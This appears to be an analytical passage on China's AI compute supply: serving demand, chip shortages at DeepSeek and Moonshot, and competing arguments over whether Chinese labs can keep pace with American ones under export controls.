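ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese AI services use about 2.1 billion H100-hours a year (237,000 H100s × 8,760 hours), seven times as many as training. The largest share, about a fifth, goes to companies that use AI through paid interfaces. About 300 million people who ask a few short questions a day need only about 1,000 H100s in total. Demand therefore depends more on how much work people give AI than on how many people use it, and agents that work for hours use far more tokens than chatbots.

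The shortage shows most clearly in serving models to users. DeepSeek stopped selling API credit for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers. Access to Kimi K3 was patchy at its launch in July 2026. K3's weights alone take up about 1.56 terabytes, which requires the memory of eleven Ascend 950DT chips. Mozilla's report lists 64 or more accelerators for serving the model.

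Low prices don't prove that chips are plentiful. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but a model that uses few of its weights per token is cheap to run, and Moonshot may accept a small margin to win customers. Moonshot charges twice as much for a version that is two to three times as fast.

The popularity of Chinese models abroad is also poor evidence of Chinese computing power. Seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. But anyone can host an open-weight model, so American data centres may handle much of that traffic on Nvidia chips. Open weights let a Chinese lab gain users without having the chips to serve them, though it usually gives up most of the revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according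 to Epoch AI.

If serving demand grew fivefold in 2026, as ChinaTalk says worldwide token use has done each year, China would need about 2.2 million H100-equivalents for serving at 55% utilisation. Serving and training together would then take up more than three-quarters of the stock inside China at the end of the year. More efficient models and chips with fast memory would reduce the number needed, but little would be left for larger training runs.

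### The case that China can keep pace

Cunningham makes the best-argued case that the total is enough, based on the small training runs that recent Chinese models have needed. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips, available for most of a year, could support a mostly domestic programme on the scale of Kimi K3. That is at most 7% of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Chinese government already helps decide who gets SMIC's wafers, and it could reserve that many chips for one lab. LongCat is some evidence that a Chinese cluster of 50,000 chips can finish a long run, and other Chinese chips could handle experiments and serving.

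A Huawei executive was more confident still, saying in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American curbs on compute, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has an obvious interest in making this claim, and Chinese labs' continued preference for Nvidia chips is evidence against it.

Cunningham's argument depends on better methods continuing to make up for smaller training runs. It would look much weaker if DeepSeek and Moonshot had large Ascend 950 clusters throughout 2027 and still pretrained their best models on Nvidia chips. A lag of more than a year on private benchmarks would also count against it.

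### The case that it will fall behind

The Council on Foreign Relations and Feith both argue that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale and that China's supply can't grow fast enough. The Council expects China's shortage to worsen as models need more compute. According to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026), DeepSeek's founder says in the leaked transcript that a lack of compute is the only thing keeping China's top labs from catching their American competitors.

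A chip shortage takes time to affect the models. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5 times a year worldwide. If the compute behind American models grows at that rate while Chinese compute doubles each year, China's lag grows by about three months a year. If Chinese compute grows by only 50% a year, the lag grows by almost seven months a year. So today's small gap is consistent with a serious shortage that began recently.

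Lower Chinese investment also widens the gap. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025, according to a Rhodium Group estimate in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). Part of that difference results from the export controls, since Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy more chips.

This argument is stronger for running models than for training them, and it assumes the controls hold. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

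The case would be seriously weakened if Chinese models were still less than six months behind American ones on private benchmarks at the end of 2027, without large new chip imports or rentals and without heavy use of American models' outputs. A much faster rise in CXMT's HBM yield would also count against it.
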